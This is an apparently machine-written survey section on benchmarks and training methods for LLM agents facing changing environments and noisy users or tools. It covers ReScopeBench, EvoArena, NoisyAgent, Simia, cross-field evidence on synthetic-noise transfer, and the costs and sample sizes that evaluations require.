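Because annotating scenarios by hand is slow, DynaWeave has a language model add events to existing tasks, including some from τ²-Bench. An event can change what the user wants, the state of the environment, or outside circumstances, such as a typhoon warning for the destination. It occurs after a particular action by the agent, at a set time on a simulated clock, or at random with a fixed seed. Some events come with a notification, and the agent has to discover the others.

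With the first of these triggers, the agent's action determines when a problem occurs. For instance, another guest can take a hotel room just after the agent has checked that it is free. The problem itself is written in advance, so a hasty agent doesn't cause more trouble than a careful one.

The scoring has to be updated when the task changes. If a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the original check would fail a correct booking, but without any check, a booking at any time would pass. DynaWeave changes the expected time to 16:00, but only if the user actually made the change. If a room becomes unavailable, the expected time stays the same, because the user has not agreed to another.

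Yang and colleagues test each new scoring program in two ways. It must agree with the original program when the events are switched off. In the stricter check, it must also reject a solution to the old task and accept one adapted to the change. This is a good way to establish that an event matters and that the task remains solvable. Yang and colleagues have produced 2,095 scenarios with 3,414 events this way and use them as training material.

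#### Separating change from difficulty

A low score on a changing task may only mean that the task is hard, so evaluators also need a score on the same kind of task without the change. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides this comparison. Agents choose among four actions in a series of cases and must work out the hidden rule that decides which action is best. In the tasks that change, the benchmark replaces one factor in the rule and reverses the effect of another partway through, without telling the agents.

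The eight models averaged 6.2 points higher without the change. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 percent with the change, on a scale where random choice earns 0. The setting is abstract, but the design isolates the effect of the change better than a benchmark that reports scores only on changing tasks.

### Changes between tasks

Keeping notes between tasks can save an agent a lot of time, but if a tool moves, the outdated notes can mislead it. An agent that starts each task with no memory doesn't have this problem.

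#### Programmed versions of a shop

*The World Won't Stay Still*, by Li, Xie and colleagues, describes ProEvolve, a system that represents an online shop as a graph of its data and the tools that connect them. A language model proposes an edit that adds a capability, creates a shortcut or removes a tool, and the system updates the code to match. It then builds new tasks from what remains of the graph. ProEvolve scores agents on whether they obtained the required facts, so renaming a tool doesn't invalidate the answer key.

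This produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. With tools removed, GPT-5 completed 45 percent of task steps, down from 56 percent in the original shop, and Qwen3-235B completed 36 percent, down from 59 percent. These drops don't measure the effect of removal alone, because the system had already added capabilities and shortcuts to the same versions, and each version has its own tasks. A language model rated the edits 4.76 out of 5 for plausibility, which is weak evidence that real shops change in this way.

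#### Chains of related tasks

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 89 command-line tasks into chains of four or five versions. The goal, such as publishing a web page on a server, stays the same throughout a chain, while file locations, permissions or commands change. Each version keeps the earlier changes and has tests that a reference solution must pass. On average across eight models, agents solved 43.6 percent of the versions but completed 21.5 percent of the chains without a failure. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 percent of the versions and completed 31.8 percent of the chains without a failure.

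This difference alone doesn't show that agents cope badly with change. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 62.8 percent chance of solving each version, it would complete about 10 percent of five-version chains even if all five versions were identical. The baseline agent also has no lasting memory, so it approaches every version as a separate task. Running the original task five times would show how much of the drop comes from repetition alone.

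When Xu and colleagues gave the agent in EvoArena a record of how earlier versions had changed, the average share of completed chains rose from 21.5 to 27.6 percent. The record seems to help, but only modestly.

#### Agents that keep notes

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ReScopeBench, the best test of memory. It has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, arranged in sequences of 16 to 32. The agent can save notes about where things are and which rules apply. At 26 points, something changes without notice. For example, a delivery folder may move while the delivery policy stays the same, so the agent should correct the folder's location in its notes and keep the rest.

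The designers first chose facts that an agent could discover with its tools, then wrote tasks that reuse those facts and changes that make some of them false. They replayed reference solutions through each sequence to check that every task was solvable. Limits on calls and other resources let an agent check what has changed but not rediscover everything. Each of the 20 models went through every sequence twice, once with its notes kept and once with them erased between tasks.

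| Model | Notes erased | Notes kept | First task after a change, notes kept | Required updates recorded after that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5% |

The first three columns are average task scores out of 100. Notes helped a great deal, and the first task after a change was much harder than usual, even for the best model. Each model was tested on only 26 changes, with one run of each, so small differences between models mean little.

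Huang and colleagues also tracked the advantage of keeping notes, measured as the score with notes minus the score without them on the same tasks. When the location or organisation of resources changed, this advantage fell by 36 points on the first affected task and had almost fully recovered by the fourth. When the change affected which tools could do a job, the advantage fell by 37 points and was still 9 points below its level before the change on the fourth task.

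Agents were better at keeping accurate notes than at correcting outdated ones. When an agent had correctly recorded everything relevant before a change, its notes included 21 percent of the new information after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. The notes kept 88 to 91 percent of the information that was still true. Programs graded the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra, one of the models being tested, graded the notes.

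ReScopeBench's task sequences carry the effects of the agent's actions forward, unlike EvoArena's command-line tasks, so a mistake in one task can affect the next. This makes ReScopeBench more realistic, but its designers still wrote every change.

### Histories of real systems

Real tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol and found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent in 12 weeks. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the tools in the servers' first versions and withdrawn 22.1 percent. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 such servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five of them silently. Many public servers may be small or abandoned projects, so a bank's payment system probably changes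 less.

Some real changes produce no error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request for GitHub's tool server to create a code repository, with only a name specified. Version 1.3 of the server makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private. An agent that relies on its notes from the older version would report success but be wrong about who can see the code.

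Benchmarks can use such changes directly. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In one task, a more accurate addition function returns totals that no longer match those in a company's ledger. They checked every wrong repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments, and 41 percent passed a test with typical inputs. Adding one input based on the release notes cut this to 6.5 percent. A benchmark that includes a real change therefore also needs a test that exercises the change, or it may reward agents that never noticed it.

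EvoArena's software tasks follow the recorded changes in 12 code repositories. After each task, it replaces the agent's solution with the developers' solution, so every agent faces the same next task. This keeps the real sequence of changes but removes the effects of the agent's mistakes on later tasks.

Real software changes can also make an agent's work easier. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, gave two models the same 255 tasks on four real releases of six desktop applications. Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in every application. In the mapping program QGIS, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 41 percent of tasks with the oldest release and 69 percent with the newest. Clearer descriptions helped, as did single operations that replaced long series of calls.

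This is consistent with the losses in ReScopeBench, because an upgrade can lower agents' performance at first and still be an improvement. Wu and colleagues excluded tasks that were impossible in any of the releases, and their agents had no notes from an older version to unlearn. They measured whether the new software is easier to use, whereas Huang and colleagues measured how much performance agents lose when they switch to it.

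The drop in an agent's score after a change matters more when changes are frequent. ReScopeBench has about one change for every 14 tasks. Suppose an agent scores 40 points lower than usual on the first task after a change, 25 lower on the second and 10 lower on the third. At ReScopeBench's rate of change, the average loss is between 5 and 6 points per task. If the agent handles 3,000 tasks between changes, the average loss is less than 0.03 points. Server histories give the rate of change per week and benchmarks give it per task, so a company has to know how many tasks its agent handles each week to compare the two.

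The new benchmarks are therefore good tests of whether an agent can notice and handle a change, but their scores don't predict how much changes will hurt an agent's work at a particular company. Evaluators could predict this better by having an agent with notes do the same work on successive real releases, in their original order and with a realistic number of tasks between them.

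## Whether robustness to synthetic noise carries over

Developers can also train agents on synthetic noise, hoping the agents will cope better with real customers and services. This usually raises scores on tests with similar noise, but it may not help with anything else. Researchers in machine translation, image recognition and robotics faced the same problem years earlier and could check their synthetic noise against real misspellings, photographs and objects. In all three fields, robustness tended to carry over when the synthetic variation included the kinds of change found in the real test.

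### Typing errors in translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) compared artificial typing errors with mistakes people had made. They produced the artificial errors by swapping neighbouring letters, shuffling the letters of a word, or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. For the natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and the writing of language learners, then replaced every word that had a known misspelling. This changed about 40 percent of the words in the German test.

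The table shows how well one system translated German talks into English after different kinds of training. The scores are in BLEU, which rates the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Keyboard typos and shuffled letters | 32.0 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
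| Natural errors | 25.8 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on synthetic keyboard typos raised the score on such typos almost to the level for clean text but didn't improve the score on natural errors, so testing only on synthetic typos would have made the problem look solved.

To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the natural German errors. In 34 percent, the writer had confused spellings that sound alike, and in 32 percent had left letters out. The artificial errors included neither kind. The system trained on natural errors also had an unfair advantage, because the misspellings in its training text and its test came from the same list. Its score of 34.6 is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle misspellings that aren't on the list.

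Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) partly reversed this result two years later in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60 percent of the training words intact and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. This training raised their system's score on natural German errors from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss those errors had caused, and lowered its score on clean text by only 0.7. For French and Czech, it recovered 28 and 21 percent of the loss.

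Much of the improvement depended on deletions, a common human error that the earlier study had left out. The German score on natural errors was 15.0 when the mixture had no deletions, but still 23.1 when it had no swaps.

The benefit also depended on how common the errors were. When natural misspellings affected only 2.4 percent of the German words, training with synthetic errors added just 0.2 BLEU. On Reddit posts, it made no clear difference, as the score rose by 0.5 for French to English and fell by 0.5 for English to French. These posts contain new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", but not especially many spelling mistakes. They were also the only fully natural text in the study, since the other tests put real misspellings into otherwise clean transcripts.

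### Altered photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison, testing 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. All the classifiers recognise the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The synthetic tests altered existing photographs with blur, simulated fog or tiny changes calculated to fool a classifier. The natural tests used unaltered pictures that researchers had gathered separately. For one of these tests, ImageNetV2, researchers repeated the procedure that produced the original ImageNet test set.

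Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. A more accurate classifier usually does better on new photographs too, even if nobody has done anything to make it robust. They therefore fitted a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test, and defined

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

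For example, if a model gets 70 percent of the new photographs right and ordinary models with the same standard accuracy get 67 percent right, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

Robustness to altered photographs was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and fog, and −0.05 for changes calculated to fool a classifier. Several models did very well on the synthetic tests but had little or no effective robustness on the natural one.

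Training on far more data was the main exception, but in the best case it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. These correlations are based on averages over many corruptions, so robustness to a particular corruption could still predict robustness to a particular natural change. Taori and colleagues found that some corruptions were much better predictors than others, but none was consistently good.

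Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the idea that robustness to synthetic noise doesn't carry over. They trained a classifier on photographs distorted by an image-processing network with randomly altered internal values and by random mixtures of simple operations. The classifier's error on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects fell from 63.9 to 53.2 percent, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same categories barely changed (from 7.9 to 8.0 percent). Training with speckle noise lowered the error on renditions only to 62.1 percent. They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped against artificial corruption helped with these too.

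But the same kind of training hardly helped when the country changed. A classifier trained on North American storefronts had an error rate of 27.2 percent on similar storefronts and 56.7 percent on French ones. Training on four kinds of altered images gave error rates between 55.4 and 59.3 percent on the French storefronts.

The two groups disagree less than they first appear to. Taori and colleagues also analysed the renditions and found that the combination of distortions gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of natural test. Distorting training images changes their texture and fine detail, which also change in a painting or a blurry photograph, but it doesn't give a classifier examples of what a French pharmacy looks like.

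By analogy, training on truncated records might well help an agent handle other truncated records, but it is less likely to help with a customer who judges the answer by an unstated standard.

### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics provides the most encouraging results. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. Their method, domain randomisation, gave the images random textures, lighting and camera positions and added up to ten irrelevant objects, instead of trying to make the simulator realistic. They reasoned that with enough variation, the real world would look to the network like just another variation.

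On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The simulated results were therefore too optimistic by a factor of at least three, but the skill carried over well enough for a robot using two of the best networks to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the randomisation to see which mattered. The table shows the average error on real photographs, in centimetres.

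| Training images | Object alone | Other objects present | Object partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No random noise in the image | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No irrelevant objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Random noise in the images made almost no difference. Irrelevant objects made a large difference when the real table also had them, but very little when it didn't.

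Later work relied more on real data. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, randomising the simulated physics was not enough for four-legged robots. Researchers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what they were still unsure of. Others adjusted the simulator until its runs matched recordings from real robots. OpenAI widened the range of variation as the agent improved, then used the trained agent on a real Rubik's Cube.

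*World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that transfer can succeed under fairly mild conditions on how well the training covers the real setting, but it still lists the sim-to-real gap among the most significant practical obstacles. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that researchers have to test transfer in the real world, because success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. It also recommends reporting how much real-world adaptation a robot needed.

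Some developers of language-model agents have adopted domain randomisation explicitly. In AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues sort noise by the part of the decision process it affects. Badly written requests affect what the agent observes, extra tools affect the actions it can choose from, misleading tool descriptions affect which choice looks best, and runtime errors affect what happens next. They then train agents on examples containing this noise. The analogy with robots is imperfect. Engineers can measure a motor and correct the simulator, but it is much harder to measure how customers will react to an agent that doesn't exist yet.

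### How NoisyAgent trains an agent

Chen and colleagues call the training method in *Learning to Act under Noise* NoisyAgent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts the same task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. The training works as follows:

1. At first, all rollouts take place in a clean environment.
2. As training continues, a language model adds user or tool noise to some of the rollouts for each task, up to half of them.
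3. Each rollout gets a reward, and the method compares it only with rollouts of the same task in the same condition.
4. When the agent does nearly as well with noise as without it, the method makes the noise more severe and adds it to more rollouts.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage, *Â*, which determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages what the agent did. With *r* as the reward, and μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in each group,

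*Â*(clean) = (*r* − μ(clean)) / σ(clean)

*Â*(noisy) = (*r* − μ(noisy)) / σ(noisy)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four clean rollouts and one of four noisy ones. The mean reward is 0.75 in the clean group and 0.25 in the noisy group, and the standard deviation is 0.43 in both. The noisy success has an advantage of 1.73, compared with 0.58 for each clean success. Each noisy failure has an advantage of −0.58, compared with −1.73 for the clean failure.

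If all eight rollouts were in one group, every success would have an advantage of 1 and every failure −1, so training would penalise the agent as much for failing under difficult conditions as under easy ones. Separate groups correct for the difference in difficulty.

Under the rule in step 4, the method treats the agent as having adapted when the robustness gap between the clean and noisy rollouts falls below 5 percentage points. It then increases the severity of the user's behaviour, the frequency of tool faults and the share of noisy rollouts.

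A weak agent can meet this threshold without being robust, because it has few points to lose. On the test tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B model had a gap of 4 points or less in four of the six domains. If the gaps were similarly small during training, the noise would become harder before the agent had learned to deal with it.

### What the training changed

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with its underlying reinforcement learning method, GSPO, applied without noise. The table shows Qwen3-8B's Avg@4 scores, in percent, on clean tasks and on AgentNoiseBench.

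| Domain | Clean: GSPO | Clean: NoisyAgent | Noisy: GSPO | Noisy: NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 46.49 | 47.59 | 31.80 | 36.40 |
| Airline | 37.50 | 40.00 | 32.50 | 38.00 |
| Telecom | 39.04 | 40.79 | 34.43 | 38.38 |
| Delivery | 21.25 | 22.25 | 16.00 | 21.50 |
| In-store services | 23.00 | 24.00 | 15.00 | 16.25 |
| Travel | 4.50 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 4.75 |

NoisyAgent did better in every domain, with and without noise, and the same was true for the larger Qwen3-32B, so luck in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Luck in the training is harder to rule out, because one fortunate run could raise the scores in all six domains at once. Chen and colleagues repeated each evaluation four times but don't report repeating the training, which took three to five days per run. The gains on clean tasks are also small. In retail, the gain of 1.1 points amounts to about 5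 more successes in 456 attempts.

Most of the improvement in the noisy scores came from ordinary training. Averaged over the six domains, GSPO training without noise raised the noisy score from 14.9 to 22.1 percent, and NoisyAgent reached 25.9 percent. Some of NoisyAgent's further 3.8-point gain may reflect better general ability, because its clean average was 1.3 points higher than GSPO's.

Effective robustness helps to separate the two. Between the untrained model and GSPO, each additional point on clean tasks came with about 0.8 points on noisy ones. At that rate, NoisyAgent's clean score predicts a noisy score of about 23.1 percent. Its actual noisy score is roughly 2.8 points higher, and that difference is its effective robustness. The same calculation gives 3.3 points for the larger model. These estimates are rough, since each uses a line through only two data points, but they suggest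 that the agents learned something from the noise that they didn't learn from ordinary training.

#### How much noise to use

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the smaller model on delivery tasks.

| Version | Noisy score | Clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Noise of fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
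| Untrained model | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Training with noise in every rollout worked worse than training with no noise, even on the noisy test. Chen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled noise destabilises training. One plausible mechanism is that a weak agent fails nearly every noisy attempt at a hard task. If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, none is better than the average, so the agent learns nothing from them.

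The translation studies also support mixing clean and noisy examples in training. Belinkov and Bisk's German system lost 9 BLEU on clean text when it was trained only on natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact in training, and the drop on clean text was less than 1 BLEU.

The evidence for raising the difficulty gradually is weaker. Doing so added 1.5 points to the noisy score, or about 6 more successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be luck.

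#### How the agent behaved

On noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls per task, compared with 13.7 for GSPO. It also wrote about twice as much, averaging 4,248 output tokens (pieces of text) compared with GSPO's 2,180. It wrote about twice as much on clean tasks too. Chen and colleagues interpret this as clearer and more efficient interaction.

Making fewer calls would help when a service limits requests, as long as the agent isn't skipping useful checks. The longer output is more of a concern because a simulated customer reads every message in full, while real customers, who often reply in a few words, may skim a long message or give up.

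Chen and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a customer who wants to return a keyboard and a mouse while the shop's tools produce rate-limit errors and corrupted fields. The untrained model collects all the necessary information, but then recommends desk lamps and discusses student discounts, and never files the return. NoisyAgent files both returns as soon as the customer confirms.

NoisyAgent completed 23 retail tasks that the untrained model failed. In 78 percent of these, the untrained model had gathered the information but not taken the final action. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. GSPO training might also have taught the model to complete tasks, so a comparison with the GSPO-trained model would have been more informative.

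### How far the test was from the training

The noise in the test resembled the noise in the training. Of the ten types that Wang and colleagues include in AgentNoiseBench, NoisyAgent's training covers at least eight:

| AgentNoiseBench type | In NoisyAgent's training? |
|---|---|
| User: ambiguous, inconsistent or redundant | Yes |
| User: topic drift | Not listed |
| User: boundary probing | Not listed, but may overlap with "out-of-scope" requests |
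| Tool: failed, incomplete or redundant | Yes |
| Tool: erroneous or misleading | Yes, as one type |

The main description of the training lists three types of user noise, and an appendix adds a fourth, out-of-scope requests, without defining it. Chen and colleagues report one score under noise for each domain and no results for individual types, so readers cannot tell whether the agent improved on topic drift, the clearest case of a type absent from training. The entire gain could come from the types it was trained on.

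Eight of AgentNoiseBench's twelve authors also worked on NoisyAgent, and both teams include researchers from Meituan. This overlap is no reason to distrust the scores, but it means the same people's ideas about noise shaped both the training and the test. If they overlooked a type of noise, it would be missing from both, and the gap wouldn't show up in the scores.

However, the test noise came from a different process than the training noise, one that included a search for wording that would most reduce a strong agent's performance. The language model that simulated the customer was also different from the one named for training. NoisyAgent's gains are therefore reasonable evidence that robustness carries over to new wording within familiar types of noise. The equivalent in translation would be handling new keyboard typos after training on other keyboard typos.

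Chen and colleagues could test transfer to unfamiliar types of noise in the simulator by leaving one type out of training, testing the agent on that type alone, and repeating this for each of the others. Karpukhin and colleagues did something similar when they removed deletions from their mixture and lost most of the benefit. If an agent trained without truncated records still handled them well, that would be much better evidence of general robustness than a higher total score.

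#### Which tasks the agent practised on

The paper also gives two different accounts of the training tasks. The main text describes synthesised tasks from the ScaleEnv pipeline, while the appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks also used for testing. If the appendix is right and the task sets overlap, the agents may have trained on tasks they were later tested on. The GSPO baseline would have had the same advantage, so the comparison would still be fair, but the results would be much weaker evidence that either method works on new tasks.

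#### Noise that the training left out

Chen and colleagues leave combined and changing noise to later work. The tool faults in their training affect a random subset of outputs, so an agent that repeats a call after a wrong answer will often get the right one. In a real system with an outdated cache, the agent might get the same wrong answer every time.

The solvability constraint also means that training never rewards an agent for giving up at the right moment, so it might make agents too persistent. The lower number of tool calls is mild evidence against this, but only for tasks the agent could complete.

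### Training on simulated feedback

Simia addresses the related question of whether an agent can learn without a running environment. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini simulate the tools. The model received descriptions of the tools, one example of a completed task and the interaction so far, then made up each tool's response. At the end, it also decided whether the agent had succeeded.

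In one study, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks that need one application, then tested it on tasks that need two or three. Before that training, the model had learned from written examples.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Plus practice in the benchmark's own environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
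| Plus practice with simulated tools | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulated tools were more useful because their output included better explanations. When an agent made a scheduling mistake, the benchmark's software returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulated tool returned an explanation that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then corrected the mistake.

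This explanation is plausible, but the advantage is small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the advantage two or three tasks in each. The result is stronger evidence that simulated feedback can roughly match the benchmark's own environment than that it outperforms it.

An agent can apparently learn useful habits from tools that get details wrong. This is still surprising, given how badly language models predicted changes to stored data in *EnvSimBench*. The inaccuracies might act as unplanned noise, although Li and colleagues didn't test this.

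The environment that Li and colleagues call real is also benchmark software, not an office where people use the calendar, so Simia shows transfer from one artificial setting to another. They acknowledge that their simulator may introduce biases that differ from real deployments. They also didn't add noise or measure the robustness gap, so Simia supports using imperfect simulators for training but doesn't show that this training makes agents robust.

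### Testing on live tools and with people

Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent with simulated customers and injected faults, so its gains with real people and on live services are still unknown. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark described by Woo and colleagues, could measure the gains on live services. It runs tasks on production tool servers, where rate limits and mismatched data formats occur naturally. Running the GSPO and NoisyAgent versions of the same model on it would show whether NoisyAgent's advantage holds for faults that its developers didn't design.

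To test how well the trained agents handle real users, evaluators could have people compare them, as Suh and colleagues did with chat assistants. In that study, training against an ordinary role-playing simulator gave no clear advantage. The same may be true of NoisyAgent, because it also learned from a language model playing the user.

The gain in use would probably be smaller than the gain on AgentNoiseBench, because many real tasks involve no serious noise. Karpukhin and colleagues saw the same effect in translation, where training on errors barely helped when errors were rare. If the retail gains of 1.1 points on clean tasks and 4.6 points on noisy ones carried over perfectly, and one task in ten were as noisy as those in the test, the expected gain would be about 1.5 points (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 4.6). Evaluators would need roughly 18,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent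 chance of detecting a gain that small.

Evaluators could get a clearer answer from fewer conversations by focusing on tasks where something went wrong. They would have to choose these tasks by what happened to the service, such as an outage in the server's records. If they chose by the errors each agent ran into, the comparison would leave out the easiest tasks of an agent that caused fewer errors.

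## What training and testing cost

Few companies can pay for 18,000 test conversations, and training an agent takes many more. In the NoisyAgent study, Chen and colleagues cite the high cost of training as one reason they kept to controlled settings. Simulated customers and tools make training possible at this scale, though it is still expensive.

### The cost of one training run

According to the main description of NoisyAgent, each training batch has 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts. The agent can write up to 32,768 tokens per rollout, so it writes at most about 67 million tokens per batch. If each of the 100 training steps uses one batch, the agent writes at most about 6.7 billion tokens over the whole run.

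Agents usually stop well before the limit. On noisy retail tasks, the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged about 15,200 tokens per rollout, including its reasoning, which would make 31 million tokens per batch. The paper's appendix also lists smaller batches of 16 tasks with 32 rollouts per task. If those settings are correct, a batch has 512 rollouts and these totals fall by three quarters.

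The totals also exclude the other models. A 72-billion-parameter model simulates the customer and writes the noise, and a 32-billion-parameter model grades the results. Each token from the simulated customer takes roughly nine times as much computation as one from the smaller agent.

Testing during training adds more rollouts. Chen and colleagues tested the agent every five steps, with four attempts per task with noise and four without. If each of the 20 tests covered all 578 tasks in the six test domains, testing took about 92,000 rollouts. Training took about 205,000, or 51,000 with the smaller batches.

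Each training run used 32 or 64 Nvidia H800 processors for three to five days, or about 2,300 to 7,700 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, a run costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000. The main comparison has eight trained agents (four methods, each at two model sizes), so training each agent three times to measure how much results vary by chance would take 24 runs.

Some of these rollouts are wasted because the method discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. An agent with a 1 percent chance of completing a task fails 64 times in a row about half the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

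Live services and real customers would be far too slow for a run of 205,000 rollouts. Rollouts on clean retail tasks make about seven tool calls each, and at that rate the run would make 1.4 million calls. A service that accepts 20 calls a minute would need 50 days to answer them. The run would also need more than 400 times as many conversations as the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected from people on τ-bench.

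### What large evaluations cost

A full evaluation needs a rollout for every combination of model, task, noise condition and repeat. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models on 100 tasks, without noise and with each of ten noise types, and runs each combination four times. That takes 44,000 rollouts (10 × 100 × 11 × 4), not counting tests that combine noise types.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested only two models on 25 tasks, but its 1,350 runs took about 58 hours. Grading took another 18 hours, partly because a language model scored each completed run five times. The agents' models ran locally, which avoided API fees, but sorting the bug reports with GPT-4o cost about $800.

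Commercial models cost more. Studies from 2026 report the following prices:

- *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, at several hundred dollars for a frontier model. A pass over SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models.
- *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs on benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Testing one agent on all the selected benchmarks cost a median of about $800.
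- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on long AI research tasks, reports average costs from $3.90 to $89.90 per task, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most expensive and scored 0.790, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50 per task.
- *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to agents over a long simulation. One run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used monthly subscriptions and estimate that API access might have cost ten times as much.

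Most of these prices are for a single pass without noise. Researchers who need to test many conditions often have to drop some. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) ran about 15,000 rollouts, capped at $1.50 each, so the total could have reached about $22,500. Part of the study tests how well agent software developed for one programming language works on another. Every ordered pair of languages needs its own test, so doubling the number of languages roughly quadruples the work. The main text reports only a five-by-five subset.

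### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and an evaluator wants to detect a drop of 5 points. A common standard is 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

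The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 for the 5 percent level and 0.84 for 80 percent power. Each 0.25 is the variance of a single success or failure when the success rate is 50 percent. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs.

Comparing the robustness of two agents is even harder because the evaluator has to estimate a clean and a noisy score for each, and the errors in all four scores add up. Detecting a 5-point difference between two robustness gaps takes about 3,140 runs for each score, or 12,560 in total.

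#### Using the same tasks in both conditions

Evaluators can reduce these numbers by running the same tasks with and without noise and comparing the results task by task. Some tasks are hard in both conditions, and pairing prevents an unlucky draw of hard tasks from looking like an effect of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models that also works for two conditions. With *K* attempts per task in each condition, the number of tasks needed is

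*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²(clean)/*K* + σ²(noisy)/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the drop to detect, and σ² is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The term ω² measures how much the true effect of noise varies from task to task. If noise lowered the success rate on every task by the same amount, ω² would be zero.

The table applies this to a 5-point drop. The calculation assumes that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and that clean and noisy success rates correlate at 0.9 across tasks.

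| Design | Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 1 | 1,570 per condition | 1,570 |
| Same tasks | 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Same tasks | 4 | 314 | 1,256 |
| Same tasks | 10 | 157 | 1,570 |

Pairing saves about 30 percent of the runs here. If the correlation were only 0.5, it would save 17 percent at one attempt per task. Repeating each task greatly reduces the number of tasks an evaluator has to write, but increases the number of runs.

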